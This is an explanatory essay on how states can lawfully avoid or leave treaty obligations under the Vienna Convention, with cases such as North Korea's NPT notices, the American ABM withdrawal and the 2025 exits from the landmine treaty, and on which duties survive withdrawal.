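# Opt-out provisions in global governance: which obligations states can leave, with climate, pandemics, asteroids and AI as cases

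## How states are bound by treaties and the ways they can get out

An opt-out provision, broadly defined, is any rule that lets a state lawfully avoid an international obligation. Such provisions are common because no world legislature can impose rules on states, and most of their obligations rest on consent. A state can decline to join a treaty, join without accepting some clauses, suspend its duties in an emergency, or leave. This freedom matters little when a treaty concerns, say, double taxation, but much more when it guards against harm that crosses borders, such as a pandemic, climate change or an accident with advanced AI, because the state that stays out may be the one whose cooperation the others most need.

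### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since January 1980, sets out rules for treaties between states. Much of it consists of default rules, which apply where a treaty's own text is silent. A Swedish legal database's entry for the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) lists 119 parties. Article 2, in the official text of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Its title doesn't matter, so covenants, protocols, charters and statutes are all treaties.

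A state usually signs a treaty before consenting to be bound by it. A state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive duties, as the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it ratifies or makes clear that it will not. It consents to be bound by ratifying, which means depositing a signed instrument with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. A vote in the national parliament does not suffice, though many constitutions also call that ratification. A state that never signed can accede in one step, with the same effect as ratification.

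A state becomes a party to a treaty only once it has consented and the treaty is in force for it. The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed sixty ratifications to enter into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by every state on a named list and is still not in force.

Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that arise from general state practice accepted as law. These rules bind states without a signature, and states cannot depart from a few of them, the peremptory norms, even by agreement. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no duties for an outsider without its consent (Article 34), but a rule written in a treaty can bind outsiders if it is also custom (Article 38). This can apply to the Convention's own rules, which LegaCarta's treaty database entry, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*,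 describes as a codification of established custom. They can therefore bind countries such as the United States, which signed the Convention in April 1970 but has not ratified it, according to the Dutch government's register, Overheid.nl's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*. The Convention itself covers only treaties that states concluded after it took effect for them, so its rules apply to the UN Charter of 1945 only where they are custom, and not all of them clearly are. The law professor Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, calls it an open question whether custom includes the Convention's rule on leaving a treaty that has no exit clause.

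An international organisation is a standing body, separate from the treaty that founds it, with members, staff and organs that take decisions. Many treaties are open to any state that deposits the right document, but under Article 4 of the Charter of the United Nations (1945), the organisation judges whether a candidate is able and willing to carry out the Charter's obligations.

The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, but Indonesia announced its departure in a letter of 20 January 1965, and the Dutch official treaty series listed the letter under denunciations (Tractatenblad, *Handvest der Verenigde Naties*, 1966). Indonesia soon returned. The Soviet bloc states that had quit the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1950s also came back. Helfer recounts that the returning states went along with the fiction that they had only paused their participation,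 and that they paid part of the dues for the years they were away.

### The devices

Helfer gives the fullest classification of these devices in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. He sorts them by whether they are formal (part of the treaty) or informal (a matter of practice), whether one state can use them alone or a group must decide, and when in the treaty's life they operate. A reservation is formal, unilateral and early. An amendment is formal and collective, and comes while the treaty is in force. Desuetude, where a treaty remains formally in force but has largely fallen out of use, is informal, collective and late.

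*IL/IR Symposium*, Swaine's published comment on the chapter, finds the line between unilateral and collective devices unsatisfying, since particular states may take control of a device that is collective on paper. Swaine also dislikes the term "escape clause" for temporary relief, because escaping implies leaving for good, but the term has stuck. The most useful of Helfer's three distinctions in practice is the stage at which a state uses a device, because a state has fewer options once it has joined.

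The simplest option is to stay out, as the United States has done with the Vienna Convention. A state that wants most of a treaty can make a reservation, a statement made when joining that excludes or changes the effect of some provisions for that state. Argentina, for example, made a reservation when it ratified the Vienna Convention in 1972, refusing to accept that a fundamental change of circumstances could justify leaving a treaty.

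In the narrow sense, an opt-out lets a state reject a rule adopted after it joined a treaty. Usually an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so a party that does nothing is not bound. Under some treaties, however, a new rule binds every party except those that reject it within a set time. Norway objected in time to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, so it is not bound by the moratorium, though it remains in the whaling convention. The World Health Organization's health regulations work the same way.

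An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation under stated conditions without leaving the treaty. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war trade treaty, allowed a country to raise barriers again when unforeseen imports seriously injured its producers. According to Helfer, governments used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Human rights treaties similarly allow derogation, in which a state suspends certain rights during a public emergency and notifies the other parties.

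The general law of treaties allows suspension without such a clause. All the parties can agree to suspend a treaty, some of them can agree, within limits, to suspend it among themselves, or a party can suspend it in response to another's material breach, meaning a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, citing Russian violations, and withdrew six months later.

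Withdrawal is a state's lawful, one-sided exit from a whole treaty or organisation. For treaties, lawyers also call it denunciation. In a letter dated 17 March 2018, the Philippines gave notice that it was leaving the Rome Statute. The letter followed the International Criminal Court prosecutor's decision to open a preliminary examination of killings in President Duterte's "war on drugs" (Balisacan, 2025, *Potential Legal Challenges to President Rodrigo Duterte's Decision to Withdraw the Philippines*). The exit took effect a year later. *An Evaluation of the “Legacy Jurisdiction” of the International Criminal Court* (Eskauriatza, 2025) examines whether the court can still pursue crimes from the years of membership.

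Some withdrawal clauses allow exit at any time, and others only after a fixed number of years, at fixed intervals, or on a particular occasion. Under some, joining a newer treaty automatically ends membership of the old one. Most clauses require a notice period, usually six or twelve months, between announcing a withdrawal and its taking effect. Few require reasons, and the main exceptions are in arms control. A supreme-interests clause, such as the one in the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences, lets a party leave when it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must name the events, but it generally decides for itself whether they suffice.

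Informal routes let a state do less while remaining a party to the treaty. Some treaties let each party write its own commitment, as the Paris Agreement does with national climate targets, so a government can promise little. A party can also fail to comply without announcing it. North Korea, for example, submitted its second periodic report under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights only in 2000, long after it was due. Helfer lists milder variants, such as a state interpreting an ambiguous clause in its own favour or withholding funds. Non-compliance is still a legal breach, although Helfer quotes the scholar Karen Alter's view that it can be "a sort of necessary safety valve".

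| Device | Who may use it | When | What remains binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out | Any state | Before it consents | Custom; for a signatory, the duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose |
| Reservation | A state joining the treaty, unless the treaty or its purpose rules the reservation out | On signing or joining | The rest of the treaty |
| Opt-out from a new rule | A party, if the treaty gives it the right | Within a set time after the rule's adoption | The treaty and its earlier rules |
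| Escape clause | A party that meets the stated conditions | While the conditions last | Every duty outside the clause |
| Suspension | Parties by agreement, or a party on a recognised ground such as another's material breach | While the treaty is in force | Duties outside the suspension; no acts that obstruct resumption |
| Withdrawal | A party with a right to leave, or with every other party's consent | Normally after a notice period | All duties until exit takes effect; afterwards custom and liability for earlier breaches |
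| Self-set commitment | Each party, if the treaty leaves the content to it | Whenever pledges fall due | Duties to submit and report |
| Quiet non-compliance | Nobody lawfully | At any time | Everything |

### The default rules

Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention govern reservations. A state may make a reservation when it signs or joins a treaty, unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty permits only certain other reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The Rome Statute and many environmental treaties ban reservations altogether.

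If a treaty has no rule on reservations, each of the other parties decides whether to accept one, and a party that does not object within twelve months is treated as having accepted it. An accepted reservation applies to both sides, so a state that has exempted itself from inspections cannot insist on inspecting a party that accepted the exemption. If a party objects, the treaty still applies between it and the reserving state unless the objecting party definitely declares otherwise, but the disputed provisions do not apply between them, to the extent of the reservation. The rules are stricter for treaties among a small group of states that each consented on the understanding that all would apply the whole text, where a reservation needs acceptance by every party. If a treaty founds an organisation, the reservation needs acceptance by its competent organ.

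When another state objects to a reservation, the reserving state can lose more of a treaty than the clause it wanted to avoid. When Algeria joined the Vienna Convention in 1988, it refused to let one party alone take certain disputes to the International Court of Justice. According to Overheid.nl, the Netherlands replied in January 1989 that most of the Convention's rules on invalidating, ending and suspending treaties would not apply between the two countries.

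A state can withdraw a reservation at any time, but the Convention gives it no right to add one after joining. In practice, however, the Secretary-General circulates a late reservation and accepts it if no state objects within twelve months, according to the United Nations handbook.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may withdraw from a treaty as the treaty's own provisions allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. A state that ignores these conditions remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing its obligations. Article 68 allows a state to revoke its notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. South Africa and the Gambia both did this after giving notice that they would leave the Rome Statute, as Helfer (2019) notes in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*. Helfer knows of no international instrument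 that expressly prohibits withdrawal, but many treaties don't mention it, and these are the hard cases. In a random sample of 142 treaties, most of them bilateral, 60 per cent had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not.

Under Article 56, a party cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit or termination clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In either case, the party must give at least twelve months' notice. The wording is a compromise between the views of two British lawyers who reported in turn to the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice presumed that a treaty with no exit clause lasts until all the parties agree to end it, with exceptions for types such as alliances and commercial treaties.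 In 1963 Humphrey Waldock preferred to sort treaties by kind, listing treaties that found international organisations among those a state could leave and disarmament treaties among those it could not. The Commission split over the lists and the final article has none, so what a treaty's "nature" implies is still disputed.

North Korea tested the rule in 1997 by trying to denounce the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, concluded that no party could leave. It reasoned that the clause had been left out deliberately, since an optional protocol to the Covenant has one, and that rights belonging to a country's people are not temporary. The Secretary-General reached the same result on different grounds, holding that Article 54 required North Korea to get the consent of every other party. Denmark refused its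 consent in writing. North Korea appears to have given way, and it submitted its overdue report three years later. Both the text and the subject matter weighed against exit in this case, so it is weak evidence for treaties where the two point in opposite directions.

Under Article 44, a party that may leave a treaty must leave all of it unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree. A state can get around this by leaving and then rejoining with a reservation, though other parties may resist. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium.

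Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only under strict conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot use the article if the treaty fixes a boundary or if its own breach caused the change. It must also notify the other parties and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months before acting. If another party objects and they find no solution within a year, either side can start a conciliation procedure, which ends in a non-binding report.

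### One treaty in three versions

Suppose forty states, all parties to the Vienna Convention, conclude a treaty that bars each of them from spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet unless the others approve. The treaty also creates a small agency, whose inspectors the parties must admit. Some years later one of the parties, Ruritania, wants to be free to spray.

In one version, the treaty allows withdrawal with twelve months' notice. Ruritania sends its letter on 1 March 2030, gives no reasons, and is out on 1 March 2031 under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention. Until then it must keep its planes grounded and let the inspectors in. If it sprays in December 2030, it remains responsible for that breach after it leaves. Ruritania might prefer to keep the ban and drop only the inspections, but Article 44 of the Convention generally requires a state to withdraw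 from the whole treaty. It could have made a reservation about inspections only when it joined, and even then the other parties could have argued that a ban nobody can check defeats the purpose of the treaty.

If the treaty had no withdrawal clause, the presumption under Article 56 would be against exit, and according to the United Nations handbook, Ruritania would bear the burden of proof. It has no evidence of what the parties intended, so it would have to argue from the nature of the treaty. Waldock's lists would have supported both sides, since the treaty founds an organisation, which suggests a right to leave, but also bans a dangerous technology, which resembles disarmament and suggests the opposite. Because the ban is permanent, Ruritania would probably lose. It could ask the other thirty-nine parties to consent to its withdrawal. It could also plead under Article 62 that warming has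 become much worse, but the others would answer that they foresaw this, since they wrote the treaty with warming in mind. If Ruritania sprayed anyway, it would be in breach of the treaty.

In the last version, the treaty again has no withdrawal clause, but the conference minutes show that the negotiators deleted a draft clause because every delegation thought the right to leave was too obvious to need stating. Ruritania can use the minutes to argue that the parties intended to allow withdrawal. If it succeeds, it may leave on twelve months' notice, as it could under the express clause. The outcome is less certain than under that clause, because scholars still disagree about how much evidence Article 56 requires, and a state that acceded later could object that it took no part in the conference and relied on the text. If the minutes had instead shown that the delegates deleted the clause to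 keep everyone in, Ruritania would be more firmly bound than in the version with no record.

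## Why treaties contain exits and how exits are made costly

The negotiators of Ruritania's spraying treaty could have prevented the argument by expressly forbidding withdrawal, but few treaties do this. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) gives one example, the 1934 agreement on the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, under which Cuba cannot end the lease unless the United States agrees or abandons the base. Most negotiators write an exit into the treaty and bargain over how hard it should be to use.

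### Exit as insurance

A government joins a treaty without knowing how burdensome it will be in ten years. Technology, neighbours and voters may change, or a tribunal may read the text more broadly than anyone expected. An exit clause limits the possible loss, as insurance does. In theory, this brings in states that would otherwise stay out and makes members more willing to accept deep commitments, which require large changes in what they do. But it also makes promises less reliable. A government with an easy exit may leave whenever compliance is inconvenient, and partners who expect this will spend less on adapting to the treaty.

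A treaty can work better when exit is allowed but costly than when it is free or forbidden. In a hypothetical example, Ruritania is considering a treaty to phase out a profitable pesticide. It sees a 60 per cent chance that the treaty works well (a gain of 10), a 20 per cent chance of mild disappointment (a loss of 5) and a 20 per cent chance of disaster (a loss of 40). Its neighbour must spend 7 on converting factories, and will earn back 10 only if Ruritania stays.

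| Exit rule | Ruritania's expected result | Chance that Ruritania stays | Neighbour's expected result from converting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | −3, so it does not join | None | None |
| Free exit | +6 | 60% | −1, so it does not convert |
| Exit at a cost of 10 | +3 | 80% | +1 |

Ruritania leaves after any disappointment if there is no penalty for leaving. With a penalty of 10, it stays through the mild disappointment, which is enough to make the neighbour's investment worthwhile, but it can still leave in the disaster.

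Real negotiators don't have these numbers. They also have few ways to set the penalty for leaving, because hardly any treaties outside trade include a credible threat of fines. As Helfer points out, they have to rely on damage to the leaver's reputation, the loss of benefits reserved for members, and sanctions from outside the treaty. A state that leaves also loses its delegates, its votes on new rules and its nationals' seats on the treaty's committees, which it wouldn't automatically lose if it stayed in and broke the rules. Even so, Helfer sees some value in a government leaving openly when it could have cheated in secret.

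The other main objection to exit clauses is that they give leverage to governments that may not want to leave. The United States once gave notice that it was withdrawing from the Warsaw Convention on air travel to force a change in the rules on airlines' liability, and revoked the notice after it succeeded. At the end of the Uruguay Round of trade talks in the 1990s, the United States and the European Communities left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and joined the new World Trade Organization. Developing countries then had to accept the whole package or lose their trade terms with the two largest markets.

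Banning withdrawal doesn't remove this leverage. The League of Nations allowed withdrawal, and Germany, Italy and Japan used the right in the 1930s, which partly explains why the UN Charter has no such clause. But some Soviet bloc states walked out of UNESCO in the 1950s even though its constitution gave them no right to leave. The United States then proposed an amendment allowing withdrawal, which UNESCO adopted. Helfer takes such episodes as a sign that banning exit may not be the best way to keep states cooperating.

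### How often states leave, and what they lose

States leave multilateral treaties more often than lawyers long assumed. Helfer counted 1,547 denunciations of and withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. From 1975, a state left some multilateral treaty about once every ten days. Yet only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had ever lost a party in this way, so a few treaties account for many of the departures. The number of exits grew over the decades, but the rate of exit relative to cumulative ratifications held steady or fell slightly.

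These figures overstate conflict because they include routine exits, such as dropping an obsolete labour convention or automatically leaving an old treaty on joining its replacement. They also understate the use of exit as leverage, because Helfer excluded threats to leave and notices that states revoked in time. In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Schmidt (2023) counted only cases in which one state left a multilateral treaty while others stayed, and found 572 between 1945 and 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications.

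The design of exit clauses gives some support to the insurance theory. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), whose random sample of 142 treaties supplied the 60 per cent figure for exit clauses, also examines why their terms differ. Helfer reports two of its findings. Notice periods are longer where each party could gain by cheating while the others comply. Waiting periods before a state may leave are longer where the treaty is meant to commit governments to a policy they might later be tempted to abandon. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) adds that the average agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause, and that more than 80 per cent of economic agreements expire on a set date unless the parties renew them.

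Investment treaties, which protect foreign companies from unfair treatment by a host government, allow a finer test. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, coded 2,536 of them by how long each would bind a government that gave notice the day after ratification. Democracies whose companies invest abroad tended to demand a longer period when the host was less democratic. They accepted easier exits when the host was democratic, which also kept their own options open. Autocracies whose companies invest abroad showed no such pattern. This is what one would expect if negotiators believe the insurance theory, but it doesn't show that fewer states would have joined without exit clauses, since nobody can observe the same treaty with and without one.

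The best data on who leaves concern international organisations. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. The typical leaver's policy preferences had diverged from those of the other members, and it was losing power relative to them. A declining state has more reason to bargain now than a rising one, which can wait. Populist or nationalist governments were not systematically more likely to leave, and organisations with strong enforcement did not lose more members than those with weak enforcement.

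These findings fit the view that exit is often a bargaining move. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimate that governments never carry out about 90 per cent of their threats to leave, although the figure depends on what counts as a threat. In 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs, and cancelled its departure before the waiting period ended. About half of the states that leave an organisation later return. Departures seldom prompt others, but a powerful state's departure can. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more states had left by 2017.

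Schmidt's study gives the clearest estimate of what a state loses by leaving a treaty. It takes the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, and compares how often the remaining members and states outside the treaty ratified agreements with the leaver before and after the exit. In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the leaver, while the states outside the treaty did not react.

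Schmidt argues that states respond chiefly to broken commitments they experienced themselves. If so, a leaver can still find willing partners elsewhere, and even among former partners the average loss is modest. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas hold that exit damages a country's general reputation for keeping commitments, but if that were the main mechanism, outsiders should have reacted too.

The loss also varies by subject. Only exits from security and economic treaties reduced cooperation in other fields. Exits from environmental treaties reduced cooperation on the environment alone. One likely reason is that the damage from leaving an environmental treaty is spread thinly across many countries, including non-members, and other countries cannot exclude the one that left from the benefits of a cleaner atmosphere. This is a problem for treaties against shared dangers, because retaliation is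 weakest where it might be most needed.

Exit may also affect how the law develops. In a separate study, Schmidt found that withdrawal leads to more reforms of the treaty the state left, but fewer reforms of similar treaties with similar members. The second effect is larger, so the net result is less new law.

### Ways to slow an exit

The simplest way to discourage exit is to require a minimum period of membership. Some investment treaties bar termination for five years and others for decades. The strictest allow notice only during a set window, and a government that misses it is bound for another full term. The Paris Agreement has a milder restriction, barring notice of withdrawal for the first three years.

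A notice period gives the other parties time to prepare or to offer the departing state concessions, and it gives that state time to reconsider or change governments. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires only three months' notice, although a state that leaves an arms control treaty unexpectedly could gain a military lead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calculates that even a four-month period would rank at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. The period is probably short because a government will not promise to stay disarmed for a year after concluding that its survival is at risk.

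| Treaty | Notice | Reasons required | Who receives the notice | If the leaver is at war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | One year | None | The Swiss government, which informs the parties | Notice given during a conflict takes effect only after peace and the return of protected persons |
| NPT (1968) | Three months | The extraordinary events | All parties and the UN Security Council | No special rule |
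| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The extraordinary events | The other party | No special rule |
| Landmine treaty (1997) | Six months | A full explanation | All parties, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council | Exit waits if the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end |

When a treaty requires a departing state to give reasons, it creates a public record of them, and other states can dispute the reasons or try to address the concerns behind them. Most notices, though, are letters of two or three paragraphs that only announce the exit. The International Labour Organization cannot require states to explain why they are withdrawing from its conventions, but it often asks for reasons and often gets them.

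Reporting to the Security Council goes further, because the Council can impose sanctions or authorise force if it finds a threat to international peace. The notice period gives it time to act. But any of the five permanent members can veto action, so this device is weak against them and the states they protect.

A supplier can also reserve the right to take back what it provided. The NPT does not oblige a state that leaves to return nuclear material, but American law requires most civil nuclear cooperation agreements to include a right of return if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council encouraged all exporters to demand a similar right. The right works best for fuel and equipment that the supplier can identify and remove. It does not cover knowledge or plants that a state built itself, such as the reactor in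 which North Korea made its plutonium.

### Who judges the extraordinary events

The supreme-interests clause dates from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The NPT's version, in Article X, added duties to explain the withdrawal and to inform the Security Council. It allows a party to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", which means the party needs nobody's permission. The party may do so "if it decides" that certain conditions exist, so it judges for itself whether they are met.

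The conditions for leaving the NPT sound strict. There must be "extraordinary events", so a change of mind is not enough. The events must relate to the treaty's subject matter, which should rule out leaving over a trade dispute. They must already "have jeopardized" the party's interests, although any harm may come later. Those interests must be "supreme", which suggests national survival or something close to it.

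But the party itself judges whether each condition is met, as the lawyer Abram Chayes, whom Helfer cites, concluded in 1972. The notice only has to describe the events that the party "regards as" having endangered it. The clause is therefore far easier to use than the rule on fundamental change of circumstances, under which other states can insist that the departing state's account of the facts be true.

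The strongest argument for some outside control over withdrawal from the NPT is that states must perform treaties in good faith. In 2008, in a case between Djibouti and France, the International Court of Justice held that a state using a self-judging clause in another treaty was still subject to this duty. A withdrawal notice based on invented events might breach it. But the NPT gives no court jurisdiction over withdrawals, so a challenger would need another basis for jurisdiction.

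### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under the treaty, asked to visit two places that might hold evidence of undeclared plutonium. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and what it considered bias in the agency. In May the Security Council called on it to reconsider. On 11 June, one day before the three-month notice period ended, North Korea agreed in talks with the United States to "suspend" its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

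On 10 January 2003, after an agreement with the United States had broken down, North Korea announced that it was ending its 1993 suspension of its notice to leave the treaty. It argued that only one day of the notice remained, so it would be out the next day. The Vienna Convention has a rule on revoking a notice but none on pausing one. If the suspension amounted to a revocation, North Korea had to give a fresh three months' notice and could not have left before 10 April. This seems the better reading, because notice is meant to give other states time to respond to the present crisis, and they could not use time that had run ten years earlier for that.

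The parties to the NPT have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal took effect in April 2003. Some doubt that its announcement met the conditions of Article X, or that a state in breach of its inspection duties could use the clause. Accepting the exit might reward a violator, but rejecting it would mean treating a nuclear-armed state as a non-nuclear party in permanent breach. The chair of a 2003 NPT meeting avoided the question by keeping North Korea's nameplate himself. Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal, but the record is less definite. In 2006 the Security Council demanded that the country retract its "announcement of withdrawal", which leaves open whether North Korea had left.

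The three-month warning was more useful in 1993, when it gave the United States a deadline for negotiations, than in 2003. After the 2003 warning, the Council adopted no resolution on North Korea's weapons until 2006, and it imposed broad sanctions only after the country tested a nuclear device that October. The penalties for the test were much heavier than those for the exit itself.

### The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

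The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither side would strike first if it could not block retaliation. On 13 December 2001 the United States gave Russia six months' notice that it would withdraw. It said it needed to develop defences that the treaty prohibited, because other states and groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction and some were also developing long-range missiles.

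These reasons related to the treaty's subject, but it is less clear that they were "events". The spread of missiles was a years-long trend, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had involved airliners. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, but Russia did not contest the American right to leave, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

The next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement not yet in force that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. But three weeks earlier the two governments had signed a new, weaker treaty reducing their deployed warheads. A powerful state had used the withdrawal clause to pursue a policy it had long wanted, and the clause's wording had done little more than delay it by six months.

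### Exits that war postpones

Treaties on the conduct of war block withdrawal in the kind of security emergency where a supreme-interests clause would allow it. Under the Geneva Conventions, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians, a state that gives notice during a conflict remains a party until peace comes and the protected people have gone home. Otherwise a government could drop its duties to prisoners just as it began to take them. No state has ever denounced the Conventions, so this rule has not been directly tested.

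The landmine treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, freezes a state's withdrawal if the state is at war six months after giving notice, whereas the Geneva rule depends on whether it is at war when it gives notice. A state that gives notice in peacetime can therefore remain bound by the landmine treaty if it is attacked before the six months end.

In 2025 five European states gave notice that they would leave the treaty while they still could: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. All cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty. None was at war when its six-month notice period ended, so the withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay.

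The procedure did not stop the five from leaving. They gave their reasons, and nobody could reject them. Notifying the Security Council could achieve little because Russia has a veto there. Past compliance was probably a bigger obstacle, because Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012 and would have to replace them if it wanted to lay any. The freeze may have hastened the departures, since a government that fears war and thinks it may need mines has good reason to leave before one starts.

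In June 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw Ukraine from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Because Russia's invasion was still under way, a withdrawal could not take effect until the fighting ended. In July, Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Several other parties objected.

The case against Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention is strong. The treaty has no suspension clause, and its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. Ukraine cannot rely on a breach by Russia, because Russia is not a party. It can argue that a full-scale invasion is a fundamental change of circumstances, which under the Vienna Convention can justify suspension as well as withdrawal. But this argument requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and the clause that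 delays a state's withdrawal until its war ends shows that they had war in mind when they wrote the treaty.

Ukraine can also appeal to self-defence. Draft articles adopted by the International Law Commission in 2011 would let a state defending itself suspend a treaty that is incompatible with that right. But they also list treaties on the law of armed conflict among those that generally continue in wartime. The landmine treaty sets up no court to decide the matter, so Ukraine can act on its own reading while the objecting states still consider it fully bound.

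## Obligations that continue after a state leaves

Finland and the four other states that left the landmine treaty may now lay anti-personnel mines, but other rules still limit where and how they do so. All five are still parties to a 1996 protocol that requires these mines to be detectable. Mines that don't disarm themselves after a set time must also be laid in fenced areas that soldiers monitor. Customary international law forbids the five states to direct any weapon at civilians. If one of them broke the landmine treaty while it was a party, it remains responsible for the breach.

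Five kinds of duty can continue after a state withdraws. Each has its own legal basis and ends in its own way, so a state released from one may still be bound by another.

| Duty | Legal basis | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for earlier breaches, and obligations already due | Article 70 of the Vienna Convention | Payment or other reparation, or a waiver by the states concerned |
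| A duty in the treaty that the state also owes under another treaty or a binding promise | Article 43 of the Vienna Convention | Lawful release from that other source |
| Custom | General state practice accepted as law | A change in the custom, or a treaty that replaces it between the parties |
| Peremptory norms | Recognition by the international community of states as a whole (Article 53 of the Vienna Convention) | Only a later peremptory norm |
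| Decisions of the UN Security Council | Articles 25 and 103 of the UN Charter | An expiry date, or a new Council decision |

### Debts and breaches from the years of membership

Under Article 70, a state no longer has to perform a treaty once its exit takes effect, but it keeps the rights and obligations already created by performance of the treaty, so it still owes any unpaid dues. A treaty can also extend some obligations past the exit. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, at the start of 2016, but the treaty covers existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves. In 2022 a tribunal ordered Italy to pay about €190 million to a British oil company to which it had refused a drilling concession. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons concerning one of the arbitrators.

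The Philippines' exit from the Rome Statute is a harder case. Under Article 127, withdrawal does not affect any matter that was already "under consideration by the Court" when the exit took effect. When the country left, the prosecutor had opened only a preliminary examination of the drug-war killings, and the judges did not authorise a full investigation until September 2021, two and a half years later. Philippine police arrested former President Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague, where his lawyers argued that a preliminary examination did not count as consideration by the Court and that the court had therefore lost its jurisdiction. The pre-trial judges rejected this argument in October 2025. On the defence's reading, a government could avoid the court's jurisdiction by leaving before the judges authorised a full investigation.

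A state can also remain responsible for a breach when no court can rule on it any more. In November 2012 Colombia gave a year's notice that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, which lets states in the Americas sue one another in the International Court of Justice. Nicaragua sued on 26 November 2013, the day before the notice ran out, and the Court accepted that it had jurisdiction under the pact. If Nicaragua had filed two days later, it could not have used the pact to bring Colombia to court, but Colombia would still have been responsible for any earlier breach.

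### The same duty from another source

Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any obligation in it to which the state "would be subject under international law independently of the treaty". Such an obligation may also come from a second treaty, like the protocol on mines, or from a public promise. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although France had never joined the 1963 treaty that banned such tests. A government that publicly promises to keep to a treaty's main rules after leaving it could therefore create a new obligation, if it shows that it intends to be bound.

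Customary law can also bind a state after it leaves a treaty. In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and arming rebels. The United States had excluded most disputes under multilateral treaties when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so the judges could not apply the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The United States argued that they could not apply the customary ban either, because the Charter had absorbed it. The Court disagreed, holding that a customary rule continues to exist alongside a treaty rule with the same content, and in 1986 it ruled against the United States. The judgment remains controversial, but its reasoning supports the argument that a state that leaves a treaty must still follow any customary rule with the same content.

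A state that leaves a treaty usually remains bound under customary law only by the prohibition or duty itself. Inspections, reporting deadlines and voting rules exist only in the treaty, so they stop applying to the state when it leaves.

### Objecting while a rule is forming

A customary rule needs general practice by states together with *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires that practice. Wide treaty membership does not by itself prove either. More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and India all stayed out, and it would be difficult to show that custom now bans the weapon outright. Finland's exit therefore changed its legal position a good deal, whereas a state leaving a treaty against genocide would gain almost nothing, because custom also bans genocide.

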